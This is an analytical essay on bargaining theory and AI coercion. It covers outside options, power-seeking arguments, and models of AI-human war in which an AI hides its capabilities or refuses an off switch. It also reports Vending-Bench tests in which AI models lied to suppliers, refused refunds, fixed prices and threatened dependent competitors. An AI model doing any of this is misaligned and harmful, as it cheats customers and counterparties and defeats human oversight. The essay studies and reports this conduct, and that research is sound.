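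Binmore and colleagues tested the two predictions in an experiment, and the principle performed well compared with the formula. A later experiment, Kahn and Murnighan's *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance that talks would end and who moved first, in every combination. The results largely refuted the theory's predictions, though behaviour tended to differ more between conditions where the predictions differed more. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. A supplier that removes the shop's alternative may therefore find that the shop still asks for more than the theory predicts.

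The principle is also less reliable when the alternative is another bargainer instead of a fixed price. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. If the item is worth 100 to one buyer and 30 to the other, the principle predicts a price of 50. They find that when everyone is very patient, any price from 50 to 100 is consistent with rational play, and the parties may also waste time or the seller may trade with the buyer who values the item less. The principle holds again if one rules out certain expectations, for instance that a buyer becomes much more likely to get the item after talks with that buyer fail. Without such limits, even a weak second buyer could help the seller, and the first buyer could have reason to drive the second away.

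A supplier can also try to reduce what the shop earns during the talks. Muthoo calls these earnings an inside option. For a married couple, the outside option is divorce and the inside option is staying married without much cooperation. If neither spouse would be better off divorced, the one who suffers less from the quarrel gets the better deal. If divorce would be very attractive to one spouse, the threat of it determines the deal and the inside options no longer matter.

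Stopping deliveries during the talks lowers the shop's inside option, because its shelves empty while the two sides argue. Another brand can matter for the same reason. The shop might never switch to it for good, but being able to sell it during a dispute would help the shop hold out. Cutting off the shop's access to that brand would then help the supplier, even if the brand was worth much less than 50.

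Attacking the shop's alternative therefore helps the supplier if the shop would otherwise leave, if it could rely on the alternative for income during a dispute, or if the talks might collapse by accident and leave it with only the alternative. In each case, the supplier must also gain more than the attack costs. If none of these three conditions holds, the shop gets 50 whether or not the other brand survives. It has little reason to prefer that the brand were still on sale, so the supplier's offer would not meet Zimmerman's first condition for coercion.

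The supplier also gains more when it can weaken more customers at once. A lie works on one shop at a time, but closing a brand affects every shop that could have stocked it. If the formula applies and the supplier deals with 20 such shops, it gains 300 by closing the brand. The shops would lose 300 in total, but each would lose only 15, so none would spend more than that to keep the brand from closing.

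## Whether skill at settlement brings skill at coercion

A supplier that wants to close down a rival brand must work out which shops could switch to that brand and what the brand is worth to them. It would need the same knowledge to design a better contract for each shop. Some AI researchers infer that a system skilled at reaching settlements will also have most of the skills needed for coercion. One can object that coercion also requires the means to do harm and the willingness to use them, and that a skilled system need not have either.

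### The shared-skills argument

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) proposed a field of research on AI that helps people and machines cooperate, and described how it might backfire. To find a deal that suits someone, an agent has to understand what that person wants, which also reveals their weaknesses. The agent must communicate with parties whose interests partly conflict with its own, so it has to learn to send messages they believe and to tell when they are lying. A supplier that bluffs needs both skills. The agent also needs ways to commit itself, and these make its threats credible as well as its promises.

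Leaving out the ability to punish might not help, because cooperation often depends on that ability. Companies can rely on each other's contracts, for example, because a court will punish a breach. A shop that can't penalise its suppliers for short deliveries can expect to receive them. *Back-fire Risks*, a course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, applies the same reasoning to social norms, which stop working if nobody can sanction violators.

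Skill at settlement and skill at coercion may also be hard to separate in training. Dafoe and colleagues think competition between groups has driven much of the growth of cooperation in biological evolution and human history. Such competition also suits machine learning, because the opponents get harder to beat as the learner improves. But an AI that learns to work with its allies this way may also learn to intimidate its rivals.

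### From good terms to power

So far the argument shows only that a good negotiator could coerce people, but the equal-split formula suggests why it might have an incentive to. Suppose a company rewards its AI agent according to the share it wins for the supplier, which is (V + dS − dB)/2. That share rises by half of whatever the agent adds to the supplier's fallback or takes away from the shop's, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one to the other. It can do both before talks begin, without threatening anybody.

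The incentive grows with the number of relationships, just as closing a rival brand was more profitable when it weakened 20 shops at once. An agent with many deals ahead therefore gains most from things that help in nearly all of them, such as money, warehouses, information about customers and control over how goods reach the market. Collecting such resources is power-seeking, and the agent could do it just by being good at its job. The incentive is weaker where the outside option principle holds, because many alternatives then have no effect on the terms.

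This is a special case of a more general worry. Carlsmith hypothesises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that AI systems that plan strategically in pursuit of unintended objectives will by default also seek power in unintended ways, because resources and open options are useful for most objectives. Turner and colleagues proved a related result about idealised agents in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), defining power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

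A simple case illustrates the idea behind the proof. An agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a single final outcome, and the other leads to a room from which the agent can reach any of three others. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so the agent has a 75 per cent chance of choosing the second door. Turner and colleagues show that many environments have similar symmetries, and that in these environments keeping options open is optimal for most goals. Their theorems apply to agents that act optimally and do not establish when real systems might seek power on a large scale.

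Philosophers have questioned how much follows from this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a strong enough claim to show that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea but doubts that it predicts much, because it's often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

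Tarsney's objection is weaker against the supplier's agent, because we know what the agent wants and the formula shows which changes would help it. This knowledge also limits what we should expect the agent to seek. An agent that negotiates with 20 shops has a reason to want a warehouse, but showing that it has a reason to want control of a government would take a much longer argument.

### The separability argument

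A negotiator who coerces people does up to four things: it finds deals that are good for both sides, claims a larger share for itself, acquires the means to hurt the other side, and decides to use them. Only the first two are plainly skills. A police officer who negotiates with kidnappers may understand ransom demands better than most kidnappers do, but this doesn't make the officer more likely to kidnap someone.

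A mediator can be very good at finding deals without claiming any of the value for itself. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes a trusted AI intermediary. Both sides tell it things they would keep from each other. Suppose a supplier would save 15 by delivering to a shop weekly instead of daily, which would cost the shop only 5. The shop would gain 15 by paying two months later, which would cost the supplier only 5. Neither mentions what it would gain, for fear that the other will charge for the concession. A mediator that hears both in confidence can propose the two changes together, which leaves each side 10 better off.

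Whether skill at settlement brings skill at coercion depends largely on what the agent's reward measures. The table lists possible rewards in its first column and shows how three actions would change each one under the equal-split formula.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Adding 20 to the total | Raising the supplier's fallback by 20 | Lowering the shop's fallback by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's share | +10 | +10 | +10 |
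| The supplier's gain over having no deal | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| The combined total | +20 | 0 | 0 |

Under the reward in the middle row, the agent would do better if the supplier had no other buyers, and it would still gain by weakening the shop, even though the reward may look like a fair measure of what a negotiator contributes. Only a reward based on the total removes the incentive to attack anyone's alternatives. A marketplace that wants both buyers and sellers to return might pay an agent this way. A supplier probably wouldn't, because the agent would have no reason to protect the supplier's share.

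Most negotiating agents will therefore have a share to claim, so for them the separability argument has to rest on their means and willingness to coerce. No matter how skilled an agent is, it can't make an effective threat if it has no leverage and the other side knows this. If the supplier's agent can only propose prices, the worst it can do to the shop is refuse to deal.

An agent's willingness to coerce is separate from its skill at coercion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals, distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Carlsmith notes that an AI's objectives can include which kinds of power-seeking are acceptable. For example, a supplier could train its agent to look for other buyers but not to interfere with the shop's alternatives. The supplier would then have to accept that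 its agent wins less than it could.

Some suppliers won't accept it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that conflict can still occur when each AI agent is aligned with the person or company it serves, because those people and companies may have different interests. An agent that does exactly what a ruthless supplier wants will be as willing to coerce as the supplier is. Making agents loyal doesn't prevent this, so somebody has to limit what they may do to third parties.

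Skill can also supply the means of coercion. Somebody who can hurt a shop only by dumping goods needs goods to dump. But an agent that is good at understanding people will sometimes learn a secret, which it can store for free and use for blackmail. An agent with access to a company's email could do serious harm by sending one message. A persuasive agent might also get other people to do the harm. The separability argument is therefore strongest for harms that require money or physical assets, and weakest for harms that require only information and a way to pass it on.

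### Abilities that may favour cooperation

If some abilities help cooperation much more than coercion, developers could work on those first. People call this differential development, and the usual example is that it would have been better to have seat belts before fast cars. Dafoe and colleagues suggest several abilities that might qualify.

One kind of commitment is multilateral, meaning that it takes effect only if all its parties consent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The dilemma disappears if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, or if the two sign a contract to the same effect. A shop would sign a contract with its supplier that penalises either side for cheating, but not one that obliges the supplier to hurt it.

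A multilateral commitment favours cooperation only if the people it affects are among those who must agree to it. Schelling's bets are contracts too. A supplier that agrees to pay a third party if it accepts less than 65 needs that party's signature, but not the signature of the shop, which bears the cost. Several suppliers could likewise sign a contract with each other to keep prices high without the shop's consent.

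Another candidate is skill at cheap talk, which means messages that require no sacrifice to send and bind nobody. Dafoe and colleagues reason that an agent can ignore such messages if listening does it more harm than good. This works against lies and empty bluffs, but less well when the sender can act on its words. A shop that ignores a supplier's threat to dump goods may still find the goods on sale across the street. The shop would be safe only if the supplier knew beforehand that the shop wouldn't listen and so saw no point in threatening.

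They also mention trusted mediators, reputation systems, norms against lying, and hardware that can prove what a machine has observed. These make it easier to tell the truth and be believed, which also helps a coercer who really can do harm. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) that if AI systems could inspect each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments might become more credible and so more attractive. A reputation for always keeping one's word is as useful for making threats as for making deals. A mediator that keeps secrets and has no stake in the terms seems the least useful of these tools for threats, at least while nobody can bribe it or steal what it knows.

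### Why a skilled bargainer may still fail to settle

Macé and his co-authors work with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict involving AI. They argue that skill at bargaining doesn't necessarily follow from the abilities that make a system intelligent. For instance, an AI might be able to take over without being good at avoiding failed negotiations, because taking over might not require that skill.

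The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* goes further and argues that even superhuman bargaining skill would not guarantee peace. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to starting one. On this view, superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev might have come just as close, because two problems would have remained.

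One problem is that reasonable rules can pick different deals. The supplier may think it fair to divide the 100 equally, and insist on 50. The shop may think it fair for both sides to gain equally over having no deal, and insist on 60. Their demands total 110, so they make no deal. A cleverer supplier wouldn't discover that its rule was mistaken, because both rules are defensible. Negotiating over which rule to use would lead to the same dispute, because each rule favours one of them.

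An agent may refuse 40 and be left with 10 because it has a policy of rejecting offers it considers unfair. Such a policy can make sense, since an agent that accepts any offer encourages others to make bad ones. An AI could pick up this policy during training or by imitating people.

The other problem is that the parties may start with different beliefs about each other. One side may think its threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff. If developers train two systems separately, these beliefs could depend on accidents such as which opponents each system faced in training. Advanced systems might reason their way to a shared standard, but the Center on Long-Term Risk sees no guarantee that training will favour systems that do.

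These claims are good reasons to doubt that intelligence brings peaceful settlement. They are weaker evidence that settlement and coercion are separate skills. An agent that insists on its own standard of fairness and misjudges its opponents may still coerce effectively as long as its victims give in. If one refuses, the agent may carry out a threat that a better negotiator would have found a way to drop.

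### Whether gains in coercive skill cancel out

Even if skill at cooperation brings skill at coercion, the effect on society could be good. Dafoe and colleagues compare coercive skill to skill at chess. If both players train, both play better, but neither wins more often. Gains in cooperative skill add up, however, because it is in everyone's interest that others become better at cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues think the chess comparison works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. But they expect deterrence to cancel much of the effect of destructive abilities too, as it has so far between countries with nuclear weapons.

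The equal-split formula shows when this works. Suppose again that the supplier can spend 5 to cost the shop 30, and the shop can spend 4 to cost the supplier 10. The supplier's share is then 49.5. The table shows what happens as the two sides get better at doing harm. The last two columns assume that the talks collapse and both sides carry out their threats.

| Change in the power to hurt | Supplier's share of a deal | Supplier if talks collapse | Shop if talks collapse |
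|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.5 | −5 | −4 |
| Each can do 10 more harm at no extra cost | 49.5 | −15 | −14 |
| Each doubles both the harm it can do and the cost of doing it | 59 | −20 | −38 |
| Only the supplier can do 10 more harm | 54.5 | −5 | −14 |

In the second row, both sides improve by the same amount, so the gains cancel exactly. If both improve in the same proportion, the stronger side's advantage grows. Even where the contract stays the same, a collapse does more damage than before. Deterrence may make a collapse less likely, but the total effect is good only if that reduction is large enough to make up for the extra damage.

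If one side has the better AI, the gains don't cancel out. In simulated consumer purchases in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers whose agents were weaker than the seller's paid about 2 per cent more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's in strength. The difference is small and came from haggling, not threats.

The imbalance could be much greater between humans and highly capable AI systems. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) starts from the fact that bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point. If AI systems can lower humanity's disagreement point, people may reach a peaceful agreement that both sides prefer to conflict and still be worse off than before AI existed.

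In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide a stock of resources. Humans have two kinds of leverage. One is dependence, the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human help. The other is the damage that humans could do if bargaining failed, measured as a fraction of what the AI could produce at full strength. An AI that doesn't care about people will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI only if:

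share of resources humans need to match their earlier position < dependence + damage

Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before. If the AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without humans, and humans could destroy another 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 35 per cent and the condition holds. Later, the AI produces five times as much and needs humans for only 5 per cent of its output. The damage humans could do is now 1 per cent of the larger output, so the right-hand side falls to 6 per cent. The condition then fails, even though people are no weaker in absolute terms and nobody has had to threaten them.

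Growth could help, since people would need only 2 per cent of the resources if these became fifty times as productive. But an AI that needed nothing from humans and had nothing to fear from them would lose something on every unit it left to them, so self-interest would give it no reason to leave them even a small share. Mohseni concludes that people would then depend on the AI caring about them.

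Mohseni assumes that human leverage will shrink and doesn't derive it from the model. The assumption could be false if AI keeps creating new tasks for which it needs people. An AI that wanted nothing humans have might also leave them alone, and the humans' disagreement point would then be what they had before. Mohseni accepts this but replies that an AI with open-ended goals would compete for land, energy and materials, and could leave people with less simply by outbidding them.

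People could also try to restore the balance by using AI agents of their own. The chess comparison would then apply again, with an AI on each side, but only if those agents were loyal to the people they represented. Mohseni makes a similar point about laws meant to protect humans after they have lost their leverage. If another AI enforces those laws, the protection depends entirely on whether that AI cares about people.

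Humans also do not bargain as a single party. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, it can make them compete until each gets no more than its disagreement point. For instance, a small group that controlled the supply of computer chips might keep its leverage long after everyone else had lost theirs.

### Goldstein's model of war between AI and humanity

Mohseni asks how good a peaceful agreement would be for humans, while the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) whether the two sides would reach one. Goldstein considers AI systems with roughly human-level power that reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. He applies a standard model of war in which, as in Sechser's model, the winner takes all the disputed resources that survive the fighting.

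Let p be the AI side's chance of winning and d the fraction of the resources that a war would destroy. Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the AI side on average and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. If each side has an even chance and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, fighting is worth 0.4 to each. Any division that gives the AI side between 0.4 and 0.6 of the resources is better for both than fighting. This bargaining range always has width d.

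Peace may still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI side puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, while humans put it at 40 per cent. The AI side will accept nothing below 0.56 and humans nothing below 0.48, which add up to 1.04, more than there is to divide. In general, the bargaining range disappears when the AI side's estimate of its chance exceeds the humans' estimate by more than d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points here.

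Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree widely about who would win a conflict, because test scores don't translate into chances of victory, the two sides have never fought before, and they may analyse the same information differently. Some people may also find it hard to believe that an AI could be an opponent. Mohseni adds a reason why humans might underestimate AI. If people would halt the development of any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system does better by hiding what it can do until nobody can stop it, unlike Schelling's coercers, who usually want to look strong.

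A second cause of war is a shift in power. Suppose there are two rounds, with 100 at stake now and 400 later. The winner of a war now would take both rounds, less the fifth that the war destroys, which leaves 400. Humans have an even chance of winning now, so they can expect 200 from fighting. If they wait, the AI side's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, and fighting later would be worth only 32 to humans. Even if the AI side gave up the entire 100 today, humans could expect no more than 132 from waiting, so they would do better to attack now.

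Both sides would prefer to divide the 500 equally and get 250 each. But humans know that once the AI side had become stronger, it could demand almost everything in the second round. If its chance of winning rose only to 60 per cent, fighting later would be worth 128 to humans. Together with all of today's 100, that would give them 228, enough to make waiting worthwhile. Sudden jumps in ability are therefore more dangerous than gradual progress.

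Some bargains would themselves shift power. Humans would lose power by letting AI systems improve themselves even a little, and AI systems would lose power by accepting an off switch. Goldstein thinks compromise on such matters is unusually difficult. Mohseni suggests making binding arrangements while humans can still halt the development of more capable systems, since any later arrangement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

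Goldstein's third cause is a lack of shared limits. In wars between countries, each side may spare the other's civilians because it wants the other to spare its own. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, so humans would have nothing comparable to threaten or spare. This also weakens the hope that destructive abilities will cancel out through deterrence, because deterrence requires each side to be able to hurt something the other values.

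In this model, war can start even when both sides are good at negotiating. When power is about to shift, both sides can agree on all the facts and see a deal they would both prefer, yet still fight because the stronger party can't commit to keeping the deal later. That supports the view that means matter separately from skill. But Goldstein assumes willingness: the two sides' goals conflict, and each will fight whenever it would benefit. We therefore can't use the model to determine whether an AI trained never to use force would behave differently.

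The model also stops being useful when one side is far stronger. Goldstein compares this situation to people stepping on anthills. As the losses from fighting shrink, so does the bargaining range, and the stronger side has little reason to bargain.

### What each argument predicts

The two arguments lead to different expectations about AI agents that researchers can test now, though such tests can't establish what much more powerful systems would do.

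| What researchers do | If the skills come together | If they can be separated |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models that get good terms with models that get poor ones | The better negotiators also extract more when they are told to use threats | Success with threats depends more on the leverage each model has |
| Train an agent only to get better terms | It starts to weaken others' alternatives when it gets the chance | It improves its own offers and alternatives, and attacks others only if its reward or instructions favour that |
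| Take away an agent's means of doing harm | It looks for other means | It stops making threats and still finds good deals |
| Train an agent not to make threats | It becomes worse at bargaining, or finds pressure that the training didn't cover | It finds as many joint gains as before, though it may claim a smaller share |

Comparing models is the weakest of these tests. A more capable model is likely to be better at almost everything, so it could be good at both settlement and coercion even if the two skills were largely unrelated. Testing one model while changing only its leverage, instructions or training is more informative.

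A model may make no threats because it is unwilling to, because it didn't notice that it could, or because the experiment gave it nothing to threaten with. Many simulated markets let agents do little more than propose prices, so an agent that behaves well in one has shown only that it can haggle. To measure a model's ability to coerce, researchers have to ask it to coerce someone. Measuring its willingness requires giving it leverage and a reason to use it, without asking for coercion.

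## AI agents bargaining in simulated markets

Simulated markets let researchers give AI agents leverage over one another, and a reason to use it, without risking anyone's money. In Vending-Bench, a test from the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, an AI model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. During 2026, several models lied to suppliers, fixed prices with competitors and profited from competitors' shortages. One model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies and then threatened to cut off the supply. The models that behaved worst didn't always earn the most.

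### How the test works

In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, each model starts with $500. It looks for suppliers, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers customers' complaints. Some suppliers are hostile, deliveries can be late, and the headline score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The Japanese news site TechFeed reports that a single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

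In the multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. In a July 2026 contest, they knew their competitors were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms, so they couldn't tell which models they faced. They could also report misconduct to management. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says that every report got the same automatic reply and nobody acted on any of them.

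Andon Labs tells the agents in the Arena to maximise their profits relative to their competitors', and says that after a year it will shut down all but the most profitable. These instructions give agents more reason to hurt each other than a simple instruction to make money would, which makes their threats more credible. If a supplier spends 5 to cost a shop 20, it has 5 less than before but has gained 15 on the shop. A supplier that cares only about its own profit would rather not carry out such a threat, but one trying to finish ahead of the shop would want to. If there is a third competitor, the supplier also falls 5 behind that one.

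### What the models did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in the single-player test. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives its average balance as $8,017.59, up from the previous record of $5,478.16, held by Google's Gemini 3. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. The model promised one customer a $3.50 refund, then wavered between paying her and ignoring her to save money.

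Opus 4.6 also played in the Arena against Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model. It got competitors to agree to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The business magazine Inc. reports that it also invented quotes to use against a supplier, and steered competitors towards expensive suppliers while keeping its own cheap ones secret. According to Futurism, it denied having done so some simulated months later. When competitors badly needed stock, it sold them KitKats and Snickers at a large markup.

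Andon Labs later tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports in the Mythos Preview system card that this version was much more aggressive than either. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off the competitor's supply to dictate its prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that a supplier hadn't billed it for. Andon Labs didn't test the final version, which Anthropic expected to behave at least modestly better.

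Opus 4.7 also deceived others in the test, but in May Opus 4.8 seemed to reverse the trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports finding none of the deception or power-seeking that earlier models had shown. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and in one run it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent after joining a cartel. It frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. It also scored worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models.

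Claude Fable 5 followed in June, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls it a partial step back. The model falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to sell to a competitor at wholesale to lock it into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, while GPT-5.5 never did.

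Five runs are too few to establish much, so Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But the number of emails doesn't fully explain the difference, because the share of emails about coordination was also more than twice as large for Fable 5.

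The July contest put Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol was the first to cheat. All three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a cent can matter a great deal. Suppose 300 customers a day want a drink and divide evenly between machines with the same price. At $2.15, each machine makes 65 cents on each of 100 bottles, or $65 a day. If Sol charged $2.14, it could make 64 cents on each of 300 bottles, or $192 a day, until it ran out of stock or the others responded. Every cartel member has this temptation, so the members need a way to punish cheats if they want the agreement to last.

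Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. TechRepublic reports that it also invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed setting price floors and dividing products between the machines. According to Vending Times, it presented itself as a wholesaler and used discounts and pricing pressure against its competitors.

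### Which of this was coercion

Most of this conduct would be wrong, and often illegal, in a real business, but only a small part of it involved threats.

| Conduct | Examples | Who loses | Is it coercive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Invented quotes, false promises of refunds, truces made in bad faith | Suppliers, customers and competitors | No |
| Collusion | Price floors, dividing up products | Customers | Not in itself, but threats may hold a cartel together |
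| Exploitation | Selling snacks at a markup to a competitor short of stock | The competitor | Only if the seller caused the shortage, on some accounts |
| Threats | Cutting off a dependent competitor, starting a price war | The competitor | Often, though the accounts disagree |

An invented quote makes the buying agent's outside option look better than it is. Suppose a supplier can't sell a can for less than $0.80 and the agent's best real alternative costs $1.60. If they split the gain equally, the price is $1.20. If the supplier believes a false quote of $1.20, the same rule gives a price of $1.00. The agent has cheated the supplier out of 20 cents a can without threatening it with anything worse than losing the sale.

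Opus 4.6's sale of snacks resembles the case of the supplier that raises its price after another brand goes bankrupt. Most philosophers would call that exploitation or hard bargaining. But Opus 4.6 had also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers. If that advice caused the shortage, Opus 4.6 helped create the weakness it profited from, and Zimmerman would have more reason to call the sale coercive.

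The clearest example of coercion is the early Mythos Preview's threat to a competitor that bought from it wholesale. The model made the competitor dependent on its supplies, then used that dependence to take control of the competitor's prices, which nobody has a right to demand. Someone who thinks coercion requires a violation of rights could still object that a business has no duty to supply a competitor unless it has signed a contract. Elhauge would ask whether the model would have stopped supplying the competitor if it couldn't make threats. If the wholesale trade was profitable, it probably wouldn't have, and the threat was contrived. But the Arena rewards finishing ahead, so cutting off a competitor might have been worthwhile in itself.

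The price-war threats from Opus 4.8 are harder to classify. It told one competitor that it and another agent had "far deeper reserves" and that the competitor "would bleed out first". A seller that loses customers to a cheaper machine would normally cut its prices anyway, so announcing the cut may only be a warning. Keeping prices ruinously low until the competitor runs out of money is more than a warning, because the seller accepts losses of its own to force the competitor back into line. But Opus 4.8 was threatening this competitor for breaking up a cartel, and customers would have gained from a price war.

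Andon Labs judged Opus 4.8 better aligned than its predecessors mainly because it had stopped deceiving people and seeking power over them. A model can therefore improve a lot by that standard and still often threaten its competitors.

Opus 5's discounts could be either promises or threats. A wholesaler's offer of a lower price to competitors that keep their own prices high is a promise, because a competitor that declines still pays the normal price. But threatening to withdraw a discount that a competitor needs to stay in business puts the same pressure on it as threatening to stop deliveries.

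### Whether ruthless models earn more

Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 over five runs of the single-player test, in which it had no competitors, as TechFeed explains. In the Arena, Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi third with about $3,200. Many news reports gave the impression that Opus 5 had cheated its way to victory over Sol and Kimi with a record balance of $11,182, and TechRepublic and Vending Times both wrongly connect this figure with the competition.

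Sol also treated its customers much better. Over six Arena runs it paid them $655 in refunds, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. The refunds cost Sol about $109 a run, which is small compared with a final balance of $7,400. Sol did not always behave well, as it had proposed a price floor and immediately undercut it, but it won while breaking far fewer agreements than Opus 5.

| Arena contest in 2026 | Result | Differences in conduct |
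|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 invented quotes and refused refunds; GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and paid refunds |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 stopped deceiving others but still fixed prices and threatened price wars |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat Fable 5 | Only Fable 5 proposed cartels |
| July | Sol beat Opus 5, which beat Kimi K3 | Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi one |

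The April contest is the best evidence that an agent can win without ruthless tactics. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicised his company's victory as a win for clean tactics. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, but Andon Labs, which ran the test, largely agreed. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none. Andon Labs' one reservation was that GPT-5.5 had joined price cartels, so its tactics were honest towards suppliers and customers but not entirely clean.

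GPT-5.5's victory shows that an agent doesn't need to lie to suppliers or cheat customers to beat one that does. The victory is weaker evidence about whether such tactics raise profits, because GPT-5.5 may simply be better at running a business, and it might have earned even more by refusing refunds. Andon Labs could test this by running the same model twice under different rules of conduct.

Giving up deception may explain only part of Opus 4.8's low scores. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and Opus 4.7's invented quotes may have helped. But Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 also made many ordinary mistakes. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. It priced Coke well above its competitors and wouldn't lower the price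 even when sales stopped.

Some of these mistakes seem to come from the way the model managed its memory. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens (units of text) as Opus 4.7. It had to compress its record of events more than twice as often, so it may have forgotten more. It did much better at a lower setting, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. A post collected by Backlist, citing the model's system card, also pointed to its poor resistance to hostile agents, which would make it easier to cheat and so lower its earnings, however honest it was.

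Misconduct and scores are more closely related in the single-player test. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 each led it at some point, and all three deceived suppliers. Fable 5 is an exception, because it also lied but scored lower than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting. The single-player test also has no competitors to threaten or make dependent, so a high score can't show that coercion improves results. At most it suggests that lying to suppliers and ignoring customers saves money when nobody checks.

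In the Arena, where agents have someone to coerce, the more ruthless model lost in April, June and July. The contests don't isolate the effect of the threats, which would require rerunning an agent without the ability to make them. So far, the results don't support the idea that the best bargainers are the most coercive, but they don't rule it out.

### Few runs and unusual instructions

There are few runs, and the opponents change from contest to contest, so a model may earn more than its predecessor because it has weaker competitors. The agents' results within a run also depend on one another, since a single cartel or price war affects everybody. Five runs with three agents are therefore much less informative than 15 separate tests. Most of the striking examples are single incidents from very long records, and we can't turn them into rates without knowing how often each model had a similar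 opportunity.

The instructions may also have encouraged misconduct. In the single-player test, Andon Labs tells the model that its bank balance is all that counts and that it should "do what it takes to maximize profits". Anthropic called this language "unusually direct in inviting single-minded optimization" but was unsure how much the wording had contributed. It advised developers to be more careful with such instructions when using Opus 4.6 than with earlier models.

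One can reply that a good employee wouldn't take such an instruction as permission to lie to suppliers. GPT-5.5 was also playing to maximise its profits, and it paid its refunds. The experiment may therefore be a fair test of what a model does when its owner cares about profit and sets no other limits, but it is less informative about what a model does when its owner does set limits. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a separate experiment that TechRepublic mentions, a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested.

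The models may also have recognized that they were in a simulation, which could make them behave worse than they would in a real business because they can reason that nobody gets hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization".

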